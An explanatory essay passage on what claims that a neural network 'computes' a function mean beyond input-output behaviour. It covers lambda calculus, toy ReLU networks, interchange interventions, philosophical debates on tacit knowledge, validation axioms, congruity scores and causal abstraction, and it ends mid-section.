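# What a claim about a neural network's learned function says beyond its inputs and outputs

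## Functions as tables, functions as rules, and what can be inspected in a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but nobody writes the weights, so a trained network can do a task without anyone knowing how. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Its researchers often describe their results in mathematical terms, saying that a network "computes addition" or "has learned a function". They usually mean more than that the network gives the right answers, but how much more depends on an old ambiguity in the word "function" and on what a person can observe and change inside a network.

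### Tables and rules

Mathematicians today mostly treat a function as a table that pairs every permitted input with exactly one output, and nothing else about the function counts. The set of permitted inputs is called the domain. For doubling on the whole numbers, the table pairs 0 with 0, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on. In *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus*, Selinger (2008) contrasts this view with the one that prevailed before the twentieth century, in which a function is a rule for calculating an output, often a formula.

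You can double a number by adding it to itself, x + x, or by multiplying it by two, 2·x. Both rules produce the same table. Two functions are extensionally equal if they give the same output for every input in the domain, which logicians write as f = g ↔ ∀x. f(x) = g(x). An intensional difference is a difference in how two functions are defined or computed, and it can exist even when all outputs agree. So x + x and 2·x are extensionally equal but intensionally different, because x + x adds two copies of the input while 2·x multiplies one copy by a constant.

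Different rules can easily agree on a few inputs, so extensional equality depends on the domain. On the domain {0, 2}, x + x is also extensionally equal to x², since 0 + 0 = 0² and 2 + 2 = 2². If we add 1 to the domain, the equality fails because 1 + 1 ≠ 1².

According to Selinger, programmers care about the rule even once the table is settled because they also want to know how long a calculation takes and how much memory it uses, and the table shows neither.

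Intensional difference, unlike extensional equality, has no single exact definition. In *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, the logician Church (1941) allowed two functions to differ because their rules differ in meaning, but he thought "difference in meaning" was vague until someone fixes a notation. He concluded that there are many degrees of intensionality. Abramsky (2017), in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, still found no agreed general theory. Nobody thinks that x + x and y + y are different rules, but whether (x + 0) + x is a different rule from x + x depends on whether adding zero counts as a step. Anyone who claims that two functions differ intensionally therefore has to say which differences count.

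"Intensional", spelled with an "s", has nothing to do with intentions. Philosophers of language often call two functions intensionally equivalent when they agree in every possible world. Arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so x + x and 2·x are equivalent by that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) makes the same point with x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1, and notes that philosophers call the finer distinction "hyperintensional". This section uses "intensional" for that finer distinction, as logicians and computer scientists do.

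### Writing a rule down

Church's notation for rules, the lambda calculus, rests on three operations.

The expression x + x stands for a number that depends on x, so the statement "x + x is greater than 10" has no truth value until x is given a value. Putting λx in front of the expression marks x as the input and turns the expression into a name for the function itself. The result, λx. x + x, is called a lambda abstraction, and it names the function that adds its input to itself. The part after the dot is called the body.

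Application hands the function an argument, as in (λx. x + x)(3). Substitution then puts the argument into the body wherever the named place occurs. If f is the doubling function, here is f(3) under each rule:

(λx. x + x)(3) → 3 + 3 → 6

(λx. 2·x)(3) → 2·3 → 6

In each line, the left arrow is a substitution and the right arrow is arithmetic. The two calculations use different expressions, 3 + 3 and 2·3, but give the same number. Someone who sees only the input 3 and the output 6 cannot tell which calculation took place.

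Abramsky describes this situation in terms of access. Someone who can only call a procedure P collects a finite piece of its table, one entry per call: P(n₁) = m₁, P(n₂) = m₂, and so on up to the last call. Someone who has the code of P can also examine the code. A lambda abstraction is code in this sense. It covers inputs that nobody has tried, because its body is the same for every input, whereas a finite record of calls is compatible with any behaviour on an untried input.

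### Weights, layers and activations

A network takes in numbers and passes them through layers. In a basic layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations depend on the input.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output. With one input number and one output number, such a network computes

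$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \, \sigma(w_j x + b_j).$$

Each j stands for one neuron. The incoming weight w_j scales the input, the bias b_j shifts the result, σ is the nonlinear function, and the output weight a_j scales the neuron's contribution to the output. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

Three tiny ReLU networks are enough for a numerical example:

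- The copying network has two neurons. Both have incoming weight 1, bias 0 and output weight 1. On input 3 the activations are 3 and 3, and the output is 1·3 + 1·3 = 6.
- The scaling network has one neuron with incoming weight 1, bias 0 and output weight 2. On input 3 its activation is 3, and the output is 2·3 = 6.
- The padded network is the scaling network plus a spare neuron with incoming weight 1, bias −1 and output weight 0. On input 3 the activations are 3 and 2, and the output is 2·3 + 0·2 = 6.

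These three networks all give the same output on every number, but they do not double negative numbers. On input −3, ReLU sets every activation to 0, so all three output 0 instead of −6. "This network computes doubling" is therefore true of them on the domain of non-negative numbers and false on any domain that contains a negative number.

Theiss and colleagues prove a general result that covers this example. In networks with one such layer, a broad class of weight changes that preserve the function exactly affect the activations in only three ways: they add, duplicate or rescale neurons. The padded network adds a neuron to the scaling network. The copying network duplicates the scaling network's neuron and splits the output weight of 2 between the copies. Rescaling gives the scaling network's neuron an incoming weight of c and an output weight of 2/c, for any positive c. The output stays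 the same, but with c = 2 the activation on input 3 is 6 instead of 3. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many more weight changes that preserve the function, across architectures including the one behind modern language models. The simplest is to swap two neurons together with their weights.

So infinitely many settings of the weights produce the same table, and it would be silly to count each setting as a new rule. Swapping two neurons is much like renaming x as y, but the copying and scaling networks differ in roughly the way that x + x differs from 2·x. Rescaling is harder to classify. With c = 2 the number doubles before it reaches the neuron, and with c = 1 it doubles afterwards. Whether those are two rules or one is again Church's question about degrees of intensionality, and we can't answer it by looking at the weights.

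Language models are far larger, but the vocabulary carries over. Most of them are transformers, which split a text into short pieces and keep a list of activations for each piece. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the calculation in layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell(x) = h_{\ell-1}(x) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell(x)),$$

leaving out a normalisation step. Here h_ℓ(x) is the full set of activations after layer ℓ on input x. The attention component, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP component transforms each position separately, and it works on h′_ℓ, the total after attention has made its addition. Because every component adds its result to a running total, researchers can isolate what any one of them contributed.

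### Reading activations and overwriting them

Anyone who has a network's files can run it and look at every number in these formulas. They can also stop the calculation partway, replace an activation with a different number, and let the rest of the network run. Barez and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since neuroscientists have nothing like the same access to a living brain. Ordinary software is enough, and *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) describes several libraries for it, including TransformerLens, NNsight and pyvene. In an example from *pyvene* (2024), a few lines of code change the activations at layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 and then collect the activations at layer 10. A customer who reaches a model only through a company's website doesn't have the files, so they can only call the model as a procedure and see its outputs.

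Reading the activations is enough to tell the copying network from the scaling network, since one has two activations and the other has one. But reading can mislead in the padded network. The spare neuron's activation there is x − 1 for every input from 1 upwards, but its output weight is 0, so it has no effect on the answer. A researcher who only read the activations could recover x − 1 with perfect accuracy and wrongly conclude that subtraction is a step on the way to the answer.

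Theiss and colleagues found the same problem in networks they trained on XOR, a task that requires an output of 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Training from random starting points produced six distinct two-neuron networks in two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions because their outputs differ elsewhere in the input space. The researchers then compared networks using the similarity between each network's activations for every pair of inputs. These patterns of similarity could be almost uncorrelated between larger networks that compute exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks that compute different functions. Similar activation patterns are therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function.

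Overwriting gives better evidence. Run each toy network on input 3 and force one activation to be 5:

| Network | Normal output | First activation set to 5 | Second activation set to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Scaling | 6 | 2·5 = 10 | no second neuron |
| Padded | 6 | 2·5 + 0·2 = 10 | 2·3 + 0·5 = 6 |

No quantity of input-output testing could tell these networks apart, and one overwritten activation separates the copying network from the other two. The results also line up with the written rules. Replace one of the two 3s in 3 + 3 with a 5 and the answer is 8; replace the only 3 in 2·3 and the answer is 10. The spare neuron shows itself as spare, because changing it changes nothing. (The number 5 is the value that the first neuron would have on input 5. When researchers take the replacement from the network's own run on another input in this way, they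 call the replacement an interchange intervention.)

In Abramsky's terms, a researcher with the files has the code, but it is awkward code. The weights have no variable names, and a person proposed the match between "first neuron" and "first x in x + x" after looking at the network. This is one reason the comparison with lambda expressions is limited.

### Circuits, and the word "mechanistic"

Much of a large network may have little to do with any one task. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that reproduces its behaviour on a task. In the padded network, the first neuron alone is a circuit for doubling numbers from 0 upwards. In the copying network, the circuit needs both neurons, since either one alone would return x. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as part of a graph whose nodes are components of the network, or patterns in its activations, and whose arrows show which nodes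 feed into which. They distinguish two ways of searching for circuits. Some researchers collect a set of questions that test an ability and look for a small set of components that recovers the network's performance on them. Others trace how the network reached its answer to one question.

Finding a circuit identifies which parts of a network produce a behavior, but not what those parts compute. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the circuit and explaining its components as separate phases of research, and reserves the name "mechanistic interpretability" for the second.

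Most people use the term "mechanistic interpretability" more loosely. For Barez and colleagues, it means studying a model by examining its internal computations, meaning its activations and the weights that produce them, in relation to its behaviour. They limit their survey to analyses that engage with the network's internals and intervene on them to support claims about cause and effect. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) includes in its definition the goal of translating the inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

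Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses of "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, at the level of its intermediate activations. The broad technical sense covers any description of a network's internals. The other two senses are cultural and refer either to work by one particular research community or to all interpretability research. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image, and its meaning has since drifted.

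Some researchers want an even stricter standard, a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude much of the field's early work, such as the work on induction heads, which help a language model continue "ABABA" with "B". Induction heads search for an earlier "A", working with other heads that attend to whatever followed it. This explains one step in the path, but not how the model recognises the repeating pattern or turns the retrieved "B" into a prediction.

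For claims about learned functions, the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" is the useful one, because the broad sense admits statements that do not help explain the output. In the padded network, "the second activation equals x − 1" is such a statement. It counts as mechanistic in the broad sense because it accurately describes the network's internals.

Suppose a researcher trains a network, tests it on the whole numbers from 0 to 100, finds no errors, and reports that it computes doubling. The researcher might mean that the outputs match the doubling table on those 101 inputs, or that they would match it on every whole number. The researcher might also mean that the network adds its input to itself, so that overwriting one copy of a 3 with a 5 would give 8, or that it multiplies its input by two, so that overwriting the 3 with a 5 would give 10. Or the claim might be that a particular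 circuit does the doubling for every input.

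## Stating the claim: what it adds to a record of outputs

"This network computes addition" can mean four things, each a stronger claim than the last. If the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and returns their sum, it has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible input pairs.

The output claim is that the network's answers match the addition table on a stated domain. If the network answers 115 to 57 + 68, the claim is false, unless the claim allows for some errors. Anyone who can run the network can test the claim, and they can test it on every input because the domain has only 10,000 pairs.

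The step claim is that the network reaches its answers through the intermediate values of a stated program. Suppose the program is the column method that children learn at school. For 57 + 68, add 7 and 8 to get 15, write down 5 and carry 1, then add 5, 6 and 1 to get 12 tens, so the answer is 125. If the network works this way, some part of it stands for the carry, and changing the carry from 1 to 0 should change the answer to 115. A network that had memorised all 10,000 answers separately would satisfy the output claim and fail this step claim, because it has no carry to change. (A lookup table is a program too, so a step claim about a lookup table would be true of the same network.)

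The single-mechanism claim is that the same parts of the network compute the answer for every input. A network could instead have two complete column adders, one for pairs whose first number is below 50 and one for the rest. It would give the right outputs and carry the one every time, but the single-mechanism claim would be false. Disabling one adder would ruin only half the sums.

The reuse claim is that the network uses the same mechanism for other tasks, or can apply it in new contexts. A language model might answer every question of the form "57 + 68 =" with a single adder, yet use different parts to add the prices of a £57 coat and a £68 pair of boots. In that case the reuse claim is false and the other three are true. If the adder were disabled, the model could still add the two prices.

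### What has to be written down

Nobody can test "the network does column addition" as it stands. A testable version looks more like this:

- **Domain:** all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each pair equally likely.
- **Tolerated error:** the claim may fail on at most 1% of pairs.
- **Program:** write a as tens digit a₁ and units digit a₀, and likewise for b. The units digit of the answer is d = (a₀ + b₀) mod 10, meaning the remainder after dividing by 10. The carry c is 1 if a₀ + b₀ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The output is 10·(a₁ + b₁ + c) + d.
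- **Location:** neuron 12 in layer 3 stands for c, and an activation above 0.5 means 1. The claim needs a similar entry for d.

An error rate means little without the domain and the weight given to each input. With 10,000 equally weighted pairs, a network could get all 100 sums of two single-digit numbers wrong, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and still meet a 1% error limit.

The program has to include variables for values between input and output. The lambda abstraction λa. λb. a + b has variables only for the two inputs, so a researcher using it has no carry to look for. The claim also has to specify where each value is in the network, because no number of failed searches could refute "there is a carry somewhere in the network". The alignment map is the rule for which activations stand for which variable. For the network with two adders, the map would need a condition, such as "neuron 12 if a is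 below 50, neuron 40 otherwise", which is a sign that the single-mechanism claim may be false.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate the output claim from the step claim in similar terms. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given distribution of data, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's activations there. They also want the explanation to be "runnable", meaning that someone could turn it into code and execute it. The definition of explanatory faithfulness sets no threshold for how close the match must be. It also considers only the match, so an account of the padded network that included the useless x − 1 would do well on it, though they separately require explanations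 to be causal.

### Fitting and guiding

Philosophers of language argued about the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, but about human speakers. In an example quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, W. V. Quine imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English. One uses an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and the other uses a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Quine commented that both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides the behaviour of only half of them.

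Fitting corresponds to the output claim and guiding to the step claim. Fitting is a weak requirement. The equations of physics fit the movements of a cyclist rounding a corner, whether or not the cyclist knows them.

We can find out which school the Danish boys attended, but most people learn their first language without grammar lessons. Quine pressed this point against Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of many adequate sets of rules a speaker uses if the speaker cannot state any of them (recounted in Budding, 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). The same question arises for a network trained only on examples of correct sums, since the examples fit every correct method of adding.

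Gareth Evans answered in 1981 with a language small enough to write out in full. Wright (1986) describes it in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a names John and F means "is bald", Fa means that John is bald.

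One theory of meaning for this language, the list theory, has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Another, the word theory, has ten axioms for the names, ten for the predicates, and a combination rule that a sentence is true if the thing named satisfies the predicate. Both theories assign the same meanings to the 100 sentences, so no test of what a speaker takes a sentence to mean could support one over the other.

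Evans proposed that the theories differ in their causal claims. The list theory ascribes 100 separate states to the speaker, each responsible for understanding one sentence. The word theory ascribes 20, one for each name and predicate. Understanding a sentence involves two of these states, and each state is used in understanding ten sentences.

Suppose a speaker forgets the name a. If the word theory is right, the speaker has lost one state and no longer understands ten sentences (Fa, Ga, Ha and the rest), but still understands the other 90. If the list theory is right, each sentence depends on its own state, so the speaker would need ten separate losses to stop understanding the same ten sentences. Nothing in the list theory makes those ten more likely to be lost together than any others. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to pick ten sentences out of 100, and only 20 of them consist of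 all the sentences with one name or one predicate. The odds of picking one of those 20 by chance are about 1 in 870 billion.

Learning gives evidence in the same way. The word theory, unlike the list theory, predicts that a speaker who has met a and F only in separate sentences will understand Fa on first hearing.

### Davies's refinement, and some objections

Martin Davies noticed that patterns of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophy blog post, describes his counterexample. A speaker stores all 100 meanings separately, as the list theory says, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and a failed supply can destroy a whole row or column. The speaker then loses sentences in exactly the groups that the word theory predicts, although the grouping comes from how the nutrients are supplied rather than from what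 the cells store.

Davies therefore looked at revision as well as loss. If one state holds the meaning of *a*, then a speaker who learns that *a* names Harry and not John should reinterpret all ten sentences at once. Cutting off a nutrient can delete ten meanings, but it can't change them from being about John to being about Harry. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) summarises the resulting account as requiring that each proposition in the theory have its own causal element in the person, and that the causal relations among those elements have the same pattern as the logical relations in the theory.

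Disabling a neuron can show that a network needs it, while overwriting its activation with the value from another input can help show what it represents. Suppose that disabling neuron 12 in a network that adds numbers spoils every sum that involves a carry. The neuron matters to those sums, but it might support the calculation without representing the carry. If changing its activation from the value for "carry" to the value for "no carry" lowers each answer by exactly ten, mere support is a poor explanation.

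According to the blog post, revision may not be conclusive, since someone could invent a cleverer version of the nutrient story in which revisions also spread for the wrong reasons. This is a fair worry about any single test, and adding tests makes the rival story more elaborate but doesn't rule it out.

Wright's main objection was that one could keep the list theory and add a hypothesis about causes, namely that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains "a". The amended list would predict the same losses without saying that the state has anything to do with John. Similarly, a researcher could report that one group of neurons in a network is active in all the sums with a carry without saying that the group stands for the carry. If the evidence shows only which answers break together, Wright seems to be right, and the weaker report is safer. But if the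 researcher can predict the new answers after a change to the network, the word "carry" adds something to the report, because the predictions come from treating the group as a 1 or a 0 in the column method.

Wright also pointed out that Evans asks for 20 states although the word theory has 21 axioms. The remaining axiom, the rule that joins a name to a predicate, has no separate state. Similarly, the copying network's two neurons stand for the two x's in x + x, but no activation stands for the plus sign, because the adding happens where the neurons feed into the output. A step claim should therefore give locations for a program's values, but it need not give one for every operation.

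Others object to calling any of this knowledge. Heal imagines a person who carries a spare heart and predicts how other people's hearts will respond to climbing stairs by testing how the spare responds. The heart's size, layout and muscle each affect a whole family of predictions, just as separate axioms would, so on Davies's account the person has a tacit theory of hearts. Heal raised the case in a debate about how people predict one another's thoughts, and it suggests that a matching causal structure isn't enough for having a theory in any ordinary sense. The objection doesn't apply to a step claim, which is only about what causes what.

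Evans denied that the 20 states are ordinary beliefs, and his reason resembles the reuse claim. A rat that once got sick from a food avoids it, and its "belief" about the food does nothing else. A person who believes that a food is poisonous might avoid it, keep it from their children or serve it to an enemy. Evans thought tacit knowledge of what "a" means is more like the rat's belief, since it serves only to speak and understand the language. One state could handle all ten sentences about John without having any other use.

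Budding applies the account to language models, using the toy example of a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network handles every prompt about the Eiffel Tower through one shared mechanism, which Davies calls a "causal common factor", changing that mechanism should alter the answers to all of them. If the network has memorised each prompt separately, each change should alter only one answer.

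Davies thought that neural networks would fail this condition, because a network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", which leaves no common feature to trigger a common process. Budding replies that similar activations can trigger a common process without being identical, and cites a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They edited weights in a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city, and its answers to rephrased prompts changed too. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The changed answers suggest that these prompts share a route through the edited weights. They don't establish that the original fact was stored there, since the edit might have inserted new information at a point that the old information only passed through.

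### Agreement at every component

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) turns the step claim into conditions that a computer can check. It treats the network and its interpretation as two programs in purely functional languages, where every operation only turns an input into an output. The network's operations are its layers, while the interpretation uses operations that people can read, such as "add the units digits". The researcher divides both programs into the same number of components and pairs them up.

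The network works with lists of numbers and the interpretation with digits or symbols, so each cut needs two functions to translate between them. The function αᵢ turns the network's activations after component i into the interpretation's values, and γᵢ turns the interpretation's values back into activations. The function α₀ translates the input.

Let Tᵢ(x) be the network's activations after its first i components on input x, and let t(x) be its final output. Let hᵢ be step i of the interpretation, and let Hᵢ be its first i steps run in sequence. Let Rᵢ be the rest of the network after component i. The inputs come from a stated distribution, and ε is the tolerated error. The four axioms must hold for every i:

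Prefix equivalence:
$$\Pr[\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(\alpha_0(x))] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Component equivalence:
$$\Pr[\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Prefix replaceability:
$$\Pr[t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_0(x))))] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Component replaceability:
$$\Pr[t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))))] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Column addition illustrates prefix and component equivalence. Step 1 adds the units digits, step 2 splits the sum into a digit and a carry, and step 3 brings in the tens digits, which steps 1 and 2 pass along unchanged. For 57 + 68, prefix equivalence at step 2 requires the network's translated activations to match the result of running the school method from the beginning, which is digit 5 and carry 1. Component equivalence tests only step 2. If the network wrongly has 14 for the units sum, the researcher applies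 step 2 to 14, gets digit 4 and carry 1, and checks whether the network has those.

The replaceability axioms go further by writing the interpretation's values into the network. The rest of the network then finishes the calculation and must give the same answer it would have given without the change. Prefix replaceability takes those values from running the school method from the beginning, while component replaceability takes them from applying step 2 to the network's own units sum.

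Checking each component alone isn't enough, because small errors add up. If each of 20 steps disagrees with the network on a different 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues note that earlier work on modular addition checked something like the two component axioms but not the prefix axioms.

They tried the axioms on a small transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula with ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and at most five variables. The task is to determine whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true, and the network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the interpretation, the first block of layers parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons evaluate the 32 possible choices of true and false values, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if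 any of them is strongly active.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of what the 34 neurons do. In the simple version, a neuron becomes active if the formula is true under any of a certain set of choices. The other version describes each neuron with a decision tree, which allows some choices to make a neuron less active. These are the resulting values of ε, each an upper limit at 95% confidence:

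| Version of the interpretation | Predicted neuron states differ from the network's | Predicted answer differs from the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple version predicts the network's answers better than the decision trees do, so a researcher who compared only outputs would pick it, even though the trees predict the network's internal states more accurately. Neither matches those states closely, since even the trees get at least one neuron wrong on up to 18% of formulas.

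Applying the axioms also requires deciding what counts as equal. In the first block, the translated clauses matched the interpretation's clauses on every test formula, as long as "x₀ or x₁" counted as the same clause as "x₁ or x₀". Requiring the same order raised ε from about 0.00004 to 0.849. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because it hardly affects the second block.

The choice matters even more in their other example, a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Earlier researchers had concluded that the network turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles, using sines and cosines at five frequencies. When Palumbo and colleagues treated two intermediate states as equal whenever they had the same effect on everything later, the interpretation matched the network perfectly. They then rounded the intermediate values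 of the second component to one decimal place and compared the numbers directly, and ε rose to 1, the worst possible value, even though the network and the interpretation were unchanged. "Tolerated error" therefore has to include a rule for when two intermediate values count as the same, as well as a percentage.

Palumbo and colleagues leave for future work two further axioms about whether a compiler could turn the interpretation back into a network. The stricter axiom requires the compiled network to have the same structure and weights as the original, while the looser one requires only the same architecture. Causal abstraction, a more widely used specification, compares the effects of matching changes to the program and the network.

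### Comparing networks without naming the program

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this test, x + x and y + y are equivalent. The scaling network implements 2·x but not x + x, because it has only one copy of its input, so 2·x and x + x are not equivalent.

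The definition depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. If an interpretation specifies only the correct output for each input, every network with those outputs implements it, and equivalence is just extensional equality. If the interpretation is the network itself, with every weight included and only one permitted way of matching it to a network, no other network implements it. Church's many degrees of intensionality lie between these extremes.

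Nobody can list every implementation of a program, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. Given two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other, in both directions. If p is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer, then

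$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2p - 1|.$$

Congruity is 1 when the two networks are indistinguishable (p = 1/2) and 0 when a network's own variant is always closer (p = 1).

To test the score, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose programs they already knew. They wrote six programs by hand that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, 3 and so on. The other two check for duplicates by counting, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no duplicates must include them all. They turned each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights but the same underlying program. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

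Networks with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 across the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. A score of 0.43 corresponds to a network's own variant being closer about 79% of the time, and 0.01 to more than 99%. The score therefore distinguished methods that accuracy could not, and it ranked two ways of sorting as more alike than sorting and counting.

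Sun and Toneva then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to finish sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that models within a family use similar circuits for this task, but that the two families use different ones. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva offered only a tentative explanation.

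These results are hard to reconcile with Theiss and colleagues' finding that networks computing the same function can have very different activation patterns. Congruity partly avoids the problem by comparing whole sets of variants, but the result then depends heavily on how researchers make the variants. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of alterations determines the level of detail at which the score compares programs. In the permutation test they knew which alterations would preserve the program, but with GPT-2 and Pythia they had to rely on earlier work to decide which parts were unimportant. A high score also doesn't identify the program the two networks share. For example, it could support the claim that two networks add in the same way without being evidence that either carries the one.

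### When the complete function gives away the weights

For some networks, the outputs reveal more about the parameters than this suggests. A single ReLU neuron with positive incoming weight w, bias b and output weight a computes a·ReLU(wx + b). Its graph is flat until x reaches −b/w, then becomes a straight line with slope a·w. The position of the bend gives b/w and the slope gives a·w, so the graph determines w, b and a up to rescaling (multiplying w and b by a positive constant and dividing a by the same constant).

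Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert extended this to deeper networks in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020). For each ReLU architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before it, they constructed a network whose outputs on a continuous region of inputs determine its weights, up to reordering neurons within a layer and rescaling them. This holds among networks of the same architecture, leaving aside some degenerate cases.

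In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), David Rolnick and Konrad Kording gave a method for recovering a network's weights in practice. It queries the network, finds the boundaries where the output bends and works out which neuron causes each one. With several inputs these boundaries are surfaces, and the method needs the surfaces of connected neurons to cross so that it can work out how the neurons are connected. When they do, it can recover the architecture as well as the weights.

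The conditions matter. The copying and padded doubling networks have the same architecture and outputs, yet no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. They fall outside Phuong and Lampert's result because they widen from one input to two neurons. Each also has more neurons than it needs, so different weights can produce the same single bend.

A claim about a network's internals therefore always goes beyond a finite record of outputs, but not always beyond the complete function on all real inputs. Rolnick and Kording's method succeeds with finitely many queries because it assumes that the network is a ReLU network of a suitable kind and that the search has found the relevant bends in the function.

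The addition network offers no such help if it accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 99, because its 10,000 answers are isolated points with no bends between them. Someone using a language model through its text interface has a similar problem, since the input is a sequence of pieces from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between two pieces. A researcher who already has the files would gain nothing by recovering the weights, and would still have to work out whether any of those weights produce a carry.

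## Testing the claimed steps by swapping activations between inputs

Palumbo and colleagues' replaceability axioms require a network's answer to stay the same when a program's values are written into the network. A more demanding test writes in a value from a different input and requires the answer to change as the program predicts. For example, the carry in 57 + 68 could be replaced with the carry from 21 + 34, which is zero.

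The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise. Researchers first used it to ask when a simple description of a complicated system, such as the weather, correctly captures the system's causes and effects. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned it into a method for testing explanations of neural networks. Barez and colleagues include it among the mathematical foundations of mechanistic interpretability, as the formal account of when a high-level description of a network is correct.

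### Two causal models and a translation

A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism that calculates it from other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a program that receives four bits, A₁ to A₄, and treats them as two pairs:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
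- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

The output C is 1 if both pairs contain equal values or neither does, and 0 if only one does. C is 1 for (1,1,0,0), where both pairs contain equal values, and for (1,0,0,1), where neither does. It is 0 for (1,1,1,0), where only the first pair does.

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. For example, if we fix B₂ at 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and everything that depends on B₂ uses the 1. Giving the program an input is also an intervention, since it fixes the values of A₁ through A₄.

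A network is a causal model too. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and nonlinear functions. L (for low-level) denotes the network, and H (for high-level) denotes the program. Run(L) is the list of values all of L's variables take when the network runs, and L_i is the network after intervention i.

Comparing the two models takes two translations. The map τ turns a full set of network values into a full set of program values. It reads each program variable from the activations that the alignment map assigns to it. The map ω turns an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the program. The program H is a causal abstraction of L if

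$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i that ω translates. On the left side, someone changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right side, they translate the change, make it in the program and run the program. Both routes have to end with the same values.

The condition includes the output claim, because i can be an intervention that sets only the inputs. It adds the step claim by also covering interventions on the values computed between the inputs and the output.

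ω doesn't have to translate everything. If two neurons together stand for B₁, then fixing only one of them has no counterpart in the program, and the condition ignores it.

### Swaps and their accuracy

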